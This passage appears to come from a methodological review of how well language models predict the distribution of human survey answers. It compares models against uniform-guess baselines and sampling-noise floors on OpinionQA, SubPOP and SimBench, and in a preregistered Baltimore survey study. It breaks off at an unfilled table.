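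A temperature that minimised the distance couldn't do worse than the unscaled probabilities either, because $\tau = 1$ leaves them unchanged. But when the prompt named only the country, scaling raised Llama's distance on GlobalOpinionQA from 0.462 to 0.546. The search for the best temperature must have gone wrong, and GPT-4's score on the books suggests that the problem wasn't limited to Llama.

The search may have stopped at too low a temperature. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to pick one option 70% of the time and the other 30%. It favoured the first by odds of about 2.5 million to 1, which would need a temperature of about 17 to become 70/30. Alternatively, some options may have had a recorded probability of zero, which no temperature can raise. Either problem could leave a model scoring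 worse than the uniform guess, but neither explains how temperature scaling made Llama worse. The 0.469 is therefore poor evidence that Llama lacked information, especially since its stated percentages scored far better than the uniform guess on both opinion datasets.

### The book ratings

With about 18 ratings behind each target, sampling noise is large. The average error of 0.115 for 30 draws implies about 0.15 for 18. A model that predicted every group's true rating distribution exactly would therefore still score about 0.15, only about 0.07 better than the uniform guess, which scored 0.223. If the true distribution were uniform for every book, the uniform guess would still score about 0.17 from sampling noise alone.

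None of the models beat the uniform guess on the book questions when the prompt only named a group. Claude Opus scored 0.210 with no group named and 0.285 with one (lower is better), because naming the group brought out stereotypes. Averaged over the five models, simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a book 13% of the time and "very likely" 25% of the time. For real Democrats, the figures were 33% and 12%. Adding five real examples to the prompt improved Opus's score to 0.207.

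The raters were paid crowd workers, and if 10% of their ratings were random, the uniform guess would gain up to about 0.02. The best steered model beat the uniform guess by only 0.016, so careless answers could matter for this dataset. We can't tell from the book ratings whether that model's lead would be larger with clean data.

### SubPOP: prompting and fine-tuning

Suh and colleagues trained their models on SubPOP, a dataset of 3,229 training questions from Pew polls outside OpinionQA, with the answer distributions of 22 groups. They tested the models on OpinionQA's 500 contentious questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which Pew does not run.

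On the OpinionQA questions, the gap between the uniform guess (0.178) and the human floor (0.031), which doesn't allow for careless answers, is 0.147 in normalised Wasserstein distance. The last column below gives the share of that gap each method closed, $(0.178 - d)/0.147$. (SimBench, the benchmark in the next section, divides by the uniform guess's distance alone.)

| Method | Wasserstein distance | Share of the gap closed |
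| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, prompted | 0.308 | −88% |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.285 | −73% |
| Llama 3 70B, told to answer as a group member | 0.209 | −21% |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted with a question and answer about the group | 0.173 | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained only on the most popular answers | 0.163 | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted with a question and answer about the group | 0.138 | 27% |
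| Llama 2 7B, trained on full distributions | 0.106 | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on full distributions | 0.094 | 57% |
| Human floor | 0.031 | 100% |

Six of the 16 combinations of base model and prompt did worse than the uniform guess, which was supposed to be an upper bound on error. Llama 3 70B did better or worse than the uniform guess depending only on the wording of the prompt. Few-shot prompting, which Meister and colleagues found very useful, closed at most 8% of the gap here. Suh and colleagues suspect that the required output format was part of the problem, since their models had not been trained to follow instructions.

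Modular Pluralism is designed to represent different communities. Six language models, each trained on text from a different community, write a comment in reply to the question. A seventh model picks the comment that best fits the group and uses it to predict the answer distribution. This reduced the error rate in naming the group's most popular answer from 72.7% with ordinary prompting to 55.6%. But its Wasserstein distance was much larger than that of the uniform guess. Suh and colleagues attribute this to the last step, because instruction-tuned models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option. A company that needed to know which answer would win might still prefer Modular Pluralism, since the uniform guess doesn't favour any answer.

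The two trained versions of Llama 2 7B learned from the same questions. The version trained only on the most popular answer to each question closed 10% of the gap, while the version trained on the share of people who chose each answer closed 49%. Most of the benefit of training therefore depended on learning how people's answers were spread.

Before training, Llama 2 7B Chat put most of its probability on particular letters, such as A, and its score of 0.308 was the worst in the table. After training on full distributions, it predicted these surveys almost as well as the base version, scoring 0.109 against 0.106.

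The results also held on the General Social Survey, where the uniform guess scored 0.208 and the floor was 0.033. The trained base models scored between 0.096 and 0.121, closing 50% to 64% of the gap between the uniform guess and the floor.

### Fine-tuning also learns the careless answers

Suh and colleagues trained their models to minimise the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(t\,\|\,q)$, where $t$ is the distribution of recorded answers and $q$ is the model's prediction. This divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $t$, so if some of the recorded answers are random, the model learns to reproduce those too.

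In the earlier example with 20% random answers, a model that kept predicting sincere opinion would incur a penalty of 0.054 bits, mainly because it assigns too little probability to the two unpopular options, whose shares random answers inflate. A model would learn respondents' tendencies to say yes or pick the first option in the same way, if those tendencies were consistent enough across questions.

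Testing on another poll from the same panel wouldn't reveal the problem, since that poll contains the same kinds of careless answers. The General Social Survey is a better check, but it also has careless respondents. Changing the loss function doesn't help either. Suh and colleagues got similar results when they trained on Wasserstein distance, which, for a single target, also reaches its minimum at the recorded distribution.

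For SubPOP, the effect is probably tiny. If 1% of answers were random, they would cause a shift of less than 0.002, whereas fine-tuning improved the models by 0.044 to 0.068 over the same kind of prompt alone. The effect could be larger with opt-in data. A researcher who knew the share of random answers could then add the same noise to the prediction inside the loss, as in the earlier correction for scores, so that training would no longer teach the model to imitate the noise.

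### Knowledge of the question and knowledge of the group

A model that clearly beats the uniform guess must have some information, but that information may be very basic. Some examples in Meister and colleagues' prompts list "Refused" as an option that 0% of people chose. If people split evenly over three real options and "Refused" counts as a fourth, the uniform guess is off by 0.25. A model with no information except that hardly anyone refuses could score a perfect 0 by splitting its prediction evenly over the other three.

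Suh and colleagues therefore tested whether their model used the group's name. They prompted it with one education level and compared its prediction with the answers of people at another level. Among real people, the distance between two groups' answers grows with the difference in their education. The trained Llama 2 7B reproduced this pattern, even though four of the six education levels were missing from its training data, while the untrained version did not. The uniform guess would fail this test, as would a model that had learned only how Americans in general answer, because each gives the same prediction for every group.

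Scores close to the uniform guess are much harder to interpret. Prompted Llama 2 7B scored 0.173, only 0.005 better. Its predictions may have been almost uniform, or sharp and correct often enough to offset the mistakes. One could test this by choosing a temperature on half of the questions and applying it to the other half. If the model then clearly beat the uniform guess, its predictions must have contained information that overconfidence had obscured. If it only matched the uniform guess, the test would have found no useful information, at least none that flattening can recover.

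*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) fits regressions that predict the share of people who chose an option from the share a model gave it, using 15 models and three surveys. The regressions don't use the question or the group, so they can do little more than correct predictions that are generally too sharp or too flat. They raised scores by an average of 16.3 points on the OpinionQA scale (multiplied by 100), and one to ten example distributions were enough to fit them.

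Much of that gain looks like hedging. On the World Values Survey, with no group named in the prompt, Kambhatla and colleagues report 15 corrected scores, one for each combination of five models and three ways of answering. Nine of them are exactly 80.3, although the original scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. If a regression predicts the same share for every option, rescaling the shares to sum to one gives the uniform guess, so 80.3 is very probably the uniform guess's score. The corrected predictions did retain some information when the prompt named a group and the model stated percentages, and their scores on this survey averaged 83.9.

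### Newer models still state distributions better than they sample them

In 2026, Jang and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point scales. When GPT-4o answered once for each of 100 invented respondents, the pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. When it stated the percentages in a single reply, the distance was 0.22. Matching the invented respondents to the people who had answered each question didn't help, so a poor mix of personas can't explain the gap. In a separate test, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer 50 times in a row.

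For researchers who need individual answers, Jang and colleagues suggest changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona from one call to the next. This lowered the distance to 0.36. The improvement was larger on questions where the changes made a persona's answers more varied, growing by 0.27 for each extra nat of entropy. Hedging would also produce this pattern, because adding almost any variety to answers this similar to one another brings them closer to those of a divided public.

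Jang and colleagues recognised this and looked for signs of real information. With the varied prompts, Democratic and Republican personas differed on 33 of 50 questions instead of 27. But the number of questions on which every persona gave the same answer also fell from six to two, which could account for up to four of the six new differences. The gaps between the parties also matched the real ones somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.68 instead of 0.57 over 25 questions. These results suggest that the added variety is not all noise, but a good deal of it could still be hedging. Jang and colleagues don't report how far a uniform guess is from the Pew answers, so it isn't clear whether their 0.36 beats a uniform guess. On Meister and colleagues' different selection of OpinionQA questions, the uniform guess scored 0.381.

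They also tested five other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on distributions written into the prompt. The models missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests when they gave one answer per call, but never by more than 0.05 when they wrote lists of 20 answers. The larger errors can't be due to the models not knowing the correct distribution, because the prompt contained it.

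Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found a similar gap on a much larger survey. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study and divided its roughly 60,000 respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. In 77% of cases, GPT-4o-mini's stated distribution was closer to the human one than 20 of its individual answers were. The individual answers were far too alike, with a standard deviation 0.423 below the human figure on average. The stated distributions were slightly too spread out, by 0.042.

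Those stated distributions were therefore too flat. The Cooperative Election Study recruits from an opt-in panel, so careless answers have probably flattened its results somewhat. If so, the stated distributions were even further from sincere opinion than the 0.042 suggests. Sampling individual answers did better on some questions where nearly everyone in a group agreed. Gong and colleagues point out that sampling is therefore reasonable when a researcher already expects agreement.

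The advantage of stated percentages depends on how a model was trained. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models do better when they state percentages, but models trained on records of human behaviour tend to do better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it stated distributions. Fine-tuning on SubPOP likewise improved the letter probabilities directly. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes training intended to make a model's repeated answers follow a distribution given in the prompt. If this succeeded, sampled answers would no longer be overconfident, but the model would still need to know the right distribution.

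## SimBench: measuring improvement over a uniform guess

A benchmark can measure improvement over a uniform guess, so that the guess itself scores zero. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses such a score to evaluate 45 language models on 20 datasets. Besides opinion polls, the datasets include some in which people rated jokes, chose between lotteries, judged whether a chatbot's reply was unsafe, or decided whom a driverless car should save.

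For a target $t$, a prediction $q$ and the uniform guess $u$, the score on one question is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV}(t,q)}{\text{TV}(t,u)}\right).$$

A perfect match scores 100, the uniform guess scores 0, and a prediction further from the target than the uniform guess scores below 0. The overconfident prediction (0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02) from the first section scored 0.84 under the OpinionQA rule. It scores 0 here because it and the uniform guess are both 0.25 from the target.

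The formula breaks down when people split evenly, since it then divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide each question's error by the average uniform distance across its whole dataset:

$$S_i = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV}(t_i,q_i)}{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j\in D}\text{TV}(t_j,u_j)}\right)$$

A model's final score is the average over 7,167 questions about each dataset's participants as a whole and 6,343 about particular demographic groups. The group questions come from five large surveys, including OpinionQA.

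For base models, Hu and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer letters as predictions. They asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages instead, because stated percentages scored better than letter probabilities for every tuned model on which they compared the two.

### Who beats the uniform guess

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 with 34.52. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Seven of those ten were tuned models that stated percentages, so models using this method can still do worse than the uniform guess. The lowest score was −21.36, for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct.

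Even the best models lost to the uniform guess on some datasets.

| Dataset | What people did | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DICES | Judged the safety of chatbot replies | 78.0 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| OpinionQA | Answered US opinion polls | 67.2 | 64.3 | 60.9 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Answered international opinion polls | 44.1 | 39.0 | 36.4 |
| Latinobarómetro | Answered Latin American opinion polls | 19.6 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
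| NumberGame | Guessed which numbers fit a hidden rule | 19.4 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Choices13k | Chose between two lotteries | 5.5 | −12.2 | 10.8 |
| OSPsychMACH | Rated manipulative statements | −9.2 | −15.8 | −33.4 |
| Jester | Rated jokes | −19.2 | −7.8 | −15.5 |
| MoralMachine | Chose whom a driverless car should save | −38.2 | −47.7 | −28.2 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes it harder for models to imitate people with cynical or otherwise unwelcome views. That could explain the results on the manipulation questions, but it is a weaker explanation for the questions about jokes and driverless cars.

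SimBench also concludes that the best model's predictions are closer to uniform than to the human answers, but the score does not support this. If people split 70/30 and a model predicts 82/18, the model scores 40, but its prediction is 0.12 from the human answers and 0.32 from uniform. A score of 40 means the model's error is 60% of the uniform guess's error, whether its predictions are too flat or too sharp.

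A model needs some information to get a positive average score, but that information can be very basic. The example question from OpinionQA lists "Refused" as a fifth option. Suppose nobody refuses and the other four options receive 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. The uniform guess puts a fifth of its probability on refusals and is 0.35 from the target. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the other four options is 0.25 from the target and scores 29. Across the whole benchmark, 39 of the 45 models scored below 29. Many of the datasets have no refusal option, so this approach wouldn't work everywhere, but the example questions from Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro each have two such options.

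Higher SimBench scores seem to go with broader knowledge. Among eight models, the scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.48 with those on competition mathematics. Larger models also tended to score higher. Extra reasoning before answering made almost no difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with it.

All five top models did worse when the prompt named a demographic group than when they predicted the general population's answers to the same question. The average drop ranged from 1.3 to 4.6 points, but reached 9.9 for groups defined by how religious they are. A model would lose some accuracy even if it ignored the group's name and made the same prediction for every group. The general population's answer distribution is a weighted average of the groups' distributions, so a single prediction can't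 be further from the population than it is from the groups on average.

The models in SimBench date from spring 2025 or earlier. The closest comparison for a newer model comes from Grief-Albert and colleagues, who used economic questions and excluded refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average distance of 0.142, against 0.271 for the uniform guess, so it would score about 48 on SimBench's scale. *BehaviorBench* tests still newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on economic games and personality questionnaires. These two led its rankings, but general-purpose models still tended to underestimate how much people's answers vary.

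### Random answers and the normalised score

Dividing by the uniform distance removes the free credit that random answers give to a uniform guess, which now scores 0 however noisy the survey is. But random answers still penalise a model that predicts sincere opinion. With a random-answer share of $\varepsilon$, its distance from the target is $\varepsilon$ times the clean uniform distance, and the uniform guess's is $1-\varepsilon$ times it. The model's score is therefore

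$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right).$$

The next table applies the question-level formula to the earlier question where sincere opinion is (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03). The sharp prediction puts every share 10% further from 0.25 than it should be, and the flat one puts every share 10% closer.

| Prediction | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
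| Sincere opinion | 100 | 95 | 89 | 75 |
| 10% too flat | 90 | 95 | 100 | 88 |
| 10% too sharp | 90 | 84 | 78 | 63 |
| Mixes up the two popular options | 11 | 7 | 2 | −8 |
| Uniform guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When 10% of answers are random, the prediction that is 10% too flat gets a perfect score, 11 points more than the truth. The model that mixes up the two popular options still falls behind the uniform guess at the same noise level as before. Normalisation divides every prediction's distance on a question by the same number, so it can't change how the predictions rank.

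Random answers cannot account for most of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 100. A model that predicted sincere opinion perfectly would score as low as Claude's 40.8 only if 37% of answers were random. The amount of noise probably differs a good deal between the 20 datasets. Eight used representative sampling, and four others, with 1,614 of the 7,167 general-population questions, recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Pew's 2019 study found that 7% of interviews from a crowdsourcing site were bogus. If 7% of answers were random, the perfect model would score 92.

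The denominator also gives noisier datasets more weight. On the question in the table, an error of 0.10 lowers the score by 22 points with clean data, but by 28 points with 20% random answers, because the uniform distance falls from 0.45 to 0.36. Datasets on which people truly disagree get extra weight in the same way. This helps explain why three models scored below zero although their average distance was smaller than the uniform guess's. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, had an average distance of 0.317, against 0.348 for the uniform guess, but scored −0.15. It must have done worse than the uniform guess mainly on datasets with small denominators.

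A researcher who knows $\varepsilon$ can correct the score by adding the same noise to the prediction, as described earlier. The prediction's distance and the denominator are then both $1-\varepsilon$ times their clean values, so the factors cancel and the score is the one clean data would have given. Because SimBench uses one denominator for each dataset, the factors cancel exactly only if all the questions in a dataset have the same random share.

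### Small samples lower the best possible score

Some SimBench targets come from very few people. NumberGame questions have about ten responses each and Choices13k questions about 17, so chance alone can change the recorded shares substantially.

Suppose people truly split 70/30 on every question in a dataset and ten of them answer each one. A model that predicts 70/30 will miss the recorded shares by 0.112 on average, and the uniform guess will miss them by 0.212. The model scores 47, and no prediction made without seeing the answers could do better on average. With 17 responses per question, the maximum expected score is 57. It also rises when opinion is more lopsided, reaching 83 for a 90/10 split with ten responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 19.4 on NumberGame therefore looks less poor than it would if a score of 100 were achievable.

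Most of the benchmark has much larger samples. In the group questions, every group has at least 300 members. If 300 people divided 45/30/15/10 over four options, chance would put the target about 0.04 from the true shares. With the uniform guess at its average distance from the target for these questions, that error would lower a perfect model's score by about 10 points.

SimBench has no human floor, but later benchmarks include something similar. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) gives 0 to an uninformed prediction and 100 to one about as close to the recorded results as another human sample of the same size would be. *BehaviorBench* reports a lower bound for the Wasserstein distance alongside its models' results.

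This kind of floor corrects only for sampling noise, because a second sample would contain just as many careless answers as the first. It also produces strange scores when samples are tiny. Two samples of ten people from a 70/30 population differ by 0.161 on average, while a perfect model differs from one of them by only 0.112. If the scale is linear between its two fixed points, the perfect model scores 195.

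### Instruction tuning and disagreement

SimBench claims that instruction tuning makes a model better at predicting people's answers when people agree and worse when they disagree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions, grouped the questions into bands by the normalised entropy of the human answers, and calculated how much tuning changed the score in each band.

Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as entropy rose, and above about 0.8 the base models did better. The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.942, but it is based on averages over bands of questions, which hide most of the variation between individual questions. A separate regression on 207,837 predictions, which also accounted for the model and the dataset, explained only 17% of the variation in error.

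Overall, the base and tuned models did about equally well. The 13 base models averaged 8.1 and their tuned versions 9.6, so the gains from tuning on one kind of question and the losses on the other nearly cancelled out.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in training. Base models are trained to predict human text and are penalised heavily for giving little probability to anything that people do write, so they learn to cover the whole range of human opinion. Tuning on human feedback instead rewards replies that people rate highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. This minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction, which gives a large penalty for putting probability where the target has almost none, but a small one for leaving out some of what the target contains. A tuned model can therefore put nearly all its probability on one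 popular answer.

Hu and colleagues support this with a mediation analysis, which tries to split the effect of tuning into a part that works through flatter or sharper predictions and a part that doesn't. Tuning lowered the normalised entropy of the predictions by 0.11. Each additional unit of entropy was associated with 15.60 more points, after adjusting for the dataset, the model family and how divided people were. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 1.74 points from sharper predictions. The rest of tuning's effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute to better instruction following, so the net gain was 4.72 points.

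Their last piece of evidence comes from Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers trained on records of psychology experiments. The base model scored 1.21, Centaur 8.54 and the ordinary instruction-tuned version 16.56. The instruction-tuned version did best where people agreed, while Centaur, like a base model, did better as disagreement increased. Hu and colleagues conclude that there are two separate ways to improve a model's predictions, and that future models might combine them.

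### How a flat base model would produce the same pattern

A base model could do relatively well on divided questions without knowing that people disagree about them, if its predictions were flat on every question.

Because the denominator is calculated over the whole dataset, the uniform guess scores 0 overall but not on each question. It scores above 0 where people are more divided than average and below 0 where they are less divided. The table shows five two-option questions with an average uniform distance of 0.24. The base model always predicts 50/50. The tuned model is off by 0.20 on every question, however divided people are, so it always scores 17.

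| Human split | Normalised entropy | Flat base model's score | Gain from tuning | Gain with question-level denominators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95/5 | 0.29 | −88 | 104 | 56 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | −67 | 83 | 50 |
| 75/25 | 0.81 | −4 | 21 | 20 |
| 60/40 | 0.97 | 58 | −42 | −100 |
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 100 | −83 | undefined |

Tuning appears to help on consensus questions and hurt on divided ones, although the tuned model is no worse at predicting disagreement than agreement. The effect switches from helping to hurting at a 70/30 split, where entropy is 0.88. If the tuned model's error were 0.26, the switch would occur at an entropy of 0.80, where Hu and colleagues found it.

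Calculating the denominator separately for each question wouldn't remove the pattern. The flat model would score 0 wherever the score is defined, and the tuned model's fixed error would lower its score more as people become more divided.

Hu and colleagues' regression gives a rough check on how flat the base models' predictions were. As respondents went from complete agreement to an even split, base models' error fell by 0.245 and tuned models' error rose by 0.100. On two-option questions, the uniform guess's error would fall by 0.50, so the base models were clearly not just guessing uniformly. But letter bias could also make the decline shallower. If the majority is equally likely to choose A or B, a model that always gives 75% to A and 25% to B has an average error of 0.50 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when people divide evenly, a fall of 0.25, even though it has no information about any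 question. Real base models must have some information, since most scored above zero and this model would score well below it, but the slope isn't evidence of that information.

Random answers add to the problem by making questions look more divided than they are. If 20% of answers are random, a sincere 95/5 split is recorded as 86/14, and its entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.58. The right-hand side of Hu and colleagues' plot may therefore contain some questions with ordinary levels of disagreement and many careless answers, and flat predictions would do well on those too.

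### Weak points in the explanation

The argument about training concerns the probabilities from which a model picks its next token, but the tuned models' scores come from percentages that they wrote down. A model can predict a completely flat distribution while being almost certain that "50% and 50%" is the right reply. The argument fits the probabilities that tuned models assign to answer letters much better, and those scored far below zero in many cases.

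The effect of tuning is also hard to separate from that of the method of asking, because every base model in the comparison gave letter probabilities and every tuned model stated percentages. The 6.46 points that Hu and colleagues attribute to following instructions thus include the effect of switching methods. The 15.60 points per unit of entropy could also reflect hedging by models that don't know the answer, since that would produce a positive figure too. The loss of 1.74 points could therefore come from tuned models hedging less.

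The Centaur comparison has the same problem. Hu and colleagues class Centaur as a base model, so its score comes from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version was scored on the percentages it wrote out.

### A partial control, and the missing one

Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the base and tuned versions of three models to state percentages, which removes the difference in method. They did not sort questions by entropy, but the answers of Democrats and the very liberal are much further from uniform than those of the other five groups, including the general public. The next table, calculated from their published distances, shows how much the tuned model reduces the error relative to its base model and to the uniform guess for each set of groups.

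| Reduction in total variation distance | Five groups with flatter answers | Democrats and the very liberal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned Qwen3 14B, compared with its base model | 0.002 | 0.076 |
| Tuned Qwen3 14B, compared with the uniform guess | 0.033 | 0.119 |
| Tuned Olmo 3 32B, compared with its base model | 0.027 | 0.063 |
| Tuned Olmo 3 32B, compared with the uniform guess | 0.068 | 0.131 |
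| Tuned Olmo 3 7B, compared with its base model | −0.008 | −0.007 |
| Tuned Olmo 3 7B, compared with the uniform guess | −0.013 | −0.019 |

For the two larger models, tuning helped more with the groups whose answers were less flat. Hu and colleagues found the same direction, so the difference in method probably doesn't fully explain their result. But the pattern is just as strong or stronger when the uniform guess replaces the base model, so base models with no information about opinion could have produced it. Seven groups and one poll on economics are limited evidence, and the two Democratic-leaning groups may be easier for tuned models to predict.

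Whether the base or tuned version did better also depended on the method. When the models answered in free text, as individuals, the base versions had errors of 0.25 to 0.27 and the tuned versions 0.37 to 0.46. When both versions stated percentages, the tuned version did better in two of the three pairs.

A proper test would add two curves to the SimBench plot. The first would show the uniform guess's score at each level of entropy, and so how much of the base models' advantage on divided questions a flat prediction can achieve without any information about the respondents. The second would show the score of a tuned model after the researcher flattens its percentages to be as spread out, on average, as the base model's, using a temperature chosen on other questions. If the base model still did better on divided questions, tuning would have removed real information about how people disagree.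 If the two did equally well, the base model's advantage would have come from flatness alone.

The plots against entropy in Hu and colleagues' paper and its appendices show base models, tuned models and the Centaur family, but neither of these controls. Hu and colleagues report the uniform guess only as an average distance over each half of the benchmark. Its curve could be plotted without running any model, because it depends only on the human answer distributions, which they have published.

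## A preregistered survey test: rankings and group differences in place of distances

A uniform guess gives every group the same answer distribution and puts the average answer to every question in the middle of the scale. It therefore gets no credit on a score that measures only differences, such as which questions get higher answers than others or which questions two groups disagree on. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used such scores in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* to test whether simulated respondents can help researchers choose survey questions. They registered their predictions before anybody had answered the survey, so the model could not have memorised the results.

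### What the researchers predicted

The Baltimore Area Survey questions a new sample of residents of Baltimore City and Baltimore County every year. Bafna and colleagues built one simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025. Each prompt contained one person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, and GPT-4.1 then answered the questions planned for 2026. The researchers registered the predictions on 8 July 2026, and 1,161 people later took the survey.

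The main test covered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey or had changed since, on subjects such as local businesses, moving house and opening windows. For each question, the researchers predicted the mean answer on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of the answers, and the gap between two groups in standard deviations. The sign of the gap shows which group gives the higher answer. The researchers then ranked the questions once by predicted value and once by observed value, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

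They also split the 2026 respondents into random halves 1,000 times and correlated the rankings from the two halves. The table shows the results for the model without fine-tuning (zero-shot) and for two versions fine-tuned on 100 respondents each. The figures for a perfect prediction come from formulas explained below.

| Rank correlation across questions | Two human halves | Highest expected for a perfect prediction | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on 2025 | Fine-tuned on 2024 |
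| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean answer | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Variance | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Black and White residents | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Full-time employed and unemployed | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

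The zero-shot model passed the registered significance tests for everything except variance and ideology. Its ranking of the mean answers was useful but fell far short of the 0.98 agreement between two halves of the human sample, so sampling noise explains almost none of the gap. Leaving out the ten questions that had appeared in the 2024 survey raised the correlation for means to 0.80, so the model's performance is unlikely to come from memorising older results.

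With only 22 questions, the estimates are imprecise. Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval for the means of 0.34 to 0.90. A coding error had discarded valid simulated answers to four questions, and correcting it changed some results considerably. The employment correlation rose from 0.43, which would have failed the test, to 0.57, while the ideology correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.08.

Among these tests, a uniform guess could earn credit only on the variance ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, a uniform guess has a variance of 0.25 with two options and 0.125 with five, so it ranks questions by their number of options. Among the 12 questions with five-point scales, the zero-shot model's correlation was only 0.03. The correlation rose to 0.66 when the researchers divided each variance by the largest value possible for that question's mean.

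### How a model can beat the other half of the sample

The version fine-tuned on 2024 data predicted the ideology gaps in half of the sample with a correlation of 0.47, while the correlation between the two halves was only 0.35. The agreement between halves is not an upper limit on a model's score, because each half contains its own sampling noise and the model's prediction contains none.

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability $R$ of the full sample from the correlation $r$ between its halves:

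$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A perfect prediction would correlate at about $\sqrt{r}$ with one half of the sample and $\sqrt{R}$ with the full sample, though these formulas are approximate for rank correlations. For ideology, the limits are 0.59 and 0.72, so the fine-tuned model's correlations of 0.47 and 0.54 leave room for improvement. Bafna and colleagues describe the zero-shot model as close to the human halves on employment, but its correlation of 0.57 is well below the 0.84 that a perfect prediction could reach.

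The human ideology ranking was noisy because conservatives and liberals differed by only 0.15 standard deviations on average. The full sample had 211 conservatives and 412 liberals, so chance alone would shift a gap measured in half the sample by about 0.12 standard deviations. A low score on such questions is little evidence of how accurately a model represents conservatives and liberals in general.

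### Shared noise shrinks a gap without reversing it

Suppose two groups, A and B, have the same random-answer share $\varepsilon$. Their recorded distributions are $t_A = (1-\varepsilon)p_A + \varepsilon u$ and $t_B = (1-\varepsilon)p_B + \varepsilon u$. The uniform part cancels when we subtract one from the other:

$$t_A - t_B = (1-\varepsilon)(p_A - p_B)$$

The gap keeps its sign. If $\varepsilon$ is the same on every question, the gaps also keep their order, and so do the mean answers, because random answers pull every mean towards 0.5 by the same fraction.

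Random answers can, however, change the order of questions ranked by variance, because they add most to the variance when the sincere mean is near an end of the scale. Take two five-point questions, one with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.06, the other with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.05. If 10% of answers are random, the variances become 0.067 and 0.072, which reverses their order. Random answers don't change the signs of the gaps in the Baltimore study, but they may change the gaps' order slightly, because the gaps are measured in standard deviations and random answers widen the spread more on some questions than on others.

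The next example compares distances and gaps. On three yes/no questions, 60%, 55% and 45% of group A sincerely say yes, against 40%, 45% and 55% of group B, and 10% of answers in both groups are random. One model ignores the group and always predicts 50% yes. A steered model correctly predicts which way each group leans but exaggerates every gap between the groups.

| | Recorded yes answers, A and B | Recorded gap (points) | Flat model's gap | Steered model's prediction, A and B | Steered model's gap |
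| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | 59%, 41% | 18 | 0 | 74%, 26% | 48 |
| Question 2 | 54.5%, 45.5% | 9 | 0 | 62%, 38% | 24 |
| Question 3 | 45.5%, 54.5% | −9 | 0 | 38%, 62% | −24 |

The flat model has the better total variation distance, 0.060 against 0.100. On clean data the distances would be 0.067 and 0.093, so the random answers increase its lead. But the steered model ranks the three gaps perfectly, while the flat model doesn't rank them at all. (A correlation with a constant is undefined, so a benchmark should count it as zero.)

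This advantage depends on scoring the order of the gaps. If we score their size instead, the flat model is off by 12 points on average and the steered model by 20. Any model that more than doubles the true gaps does worse on this measure than one that predicts no gaps.

### Right direction, wrong size

Bafna and colleagues published every predicted and observed gap, so the same check is possible for GPT-4.1. Always predicting no gap would give an average error equal to the average size of the observed gaps, so GPT-4.1 needs a smaller average error to beat that baseline.

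| Zero-shot GPT-4.1, 21 questions | Rank correlation, with sign | Rank correlation, size only | Average error if no gap is predicted | GPT-4.1's average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
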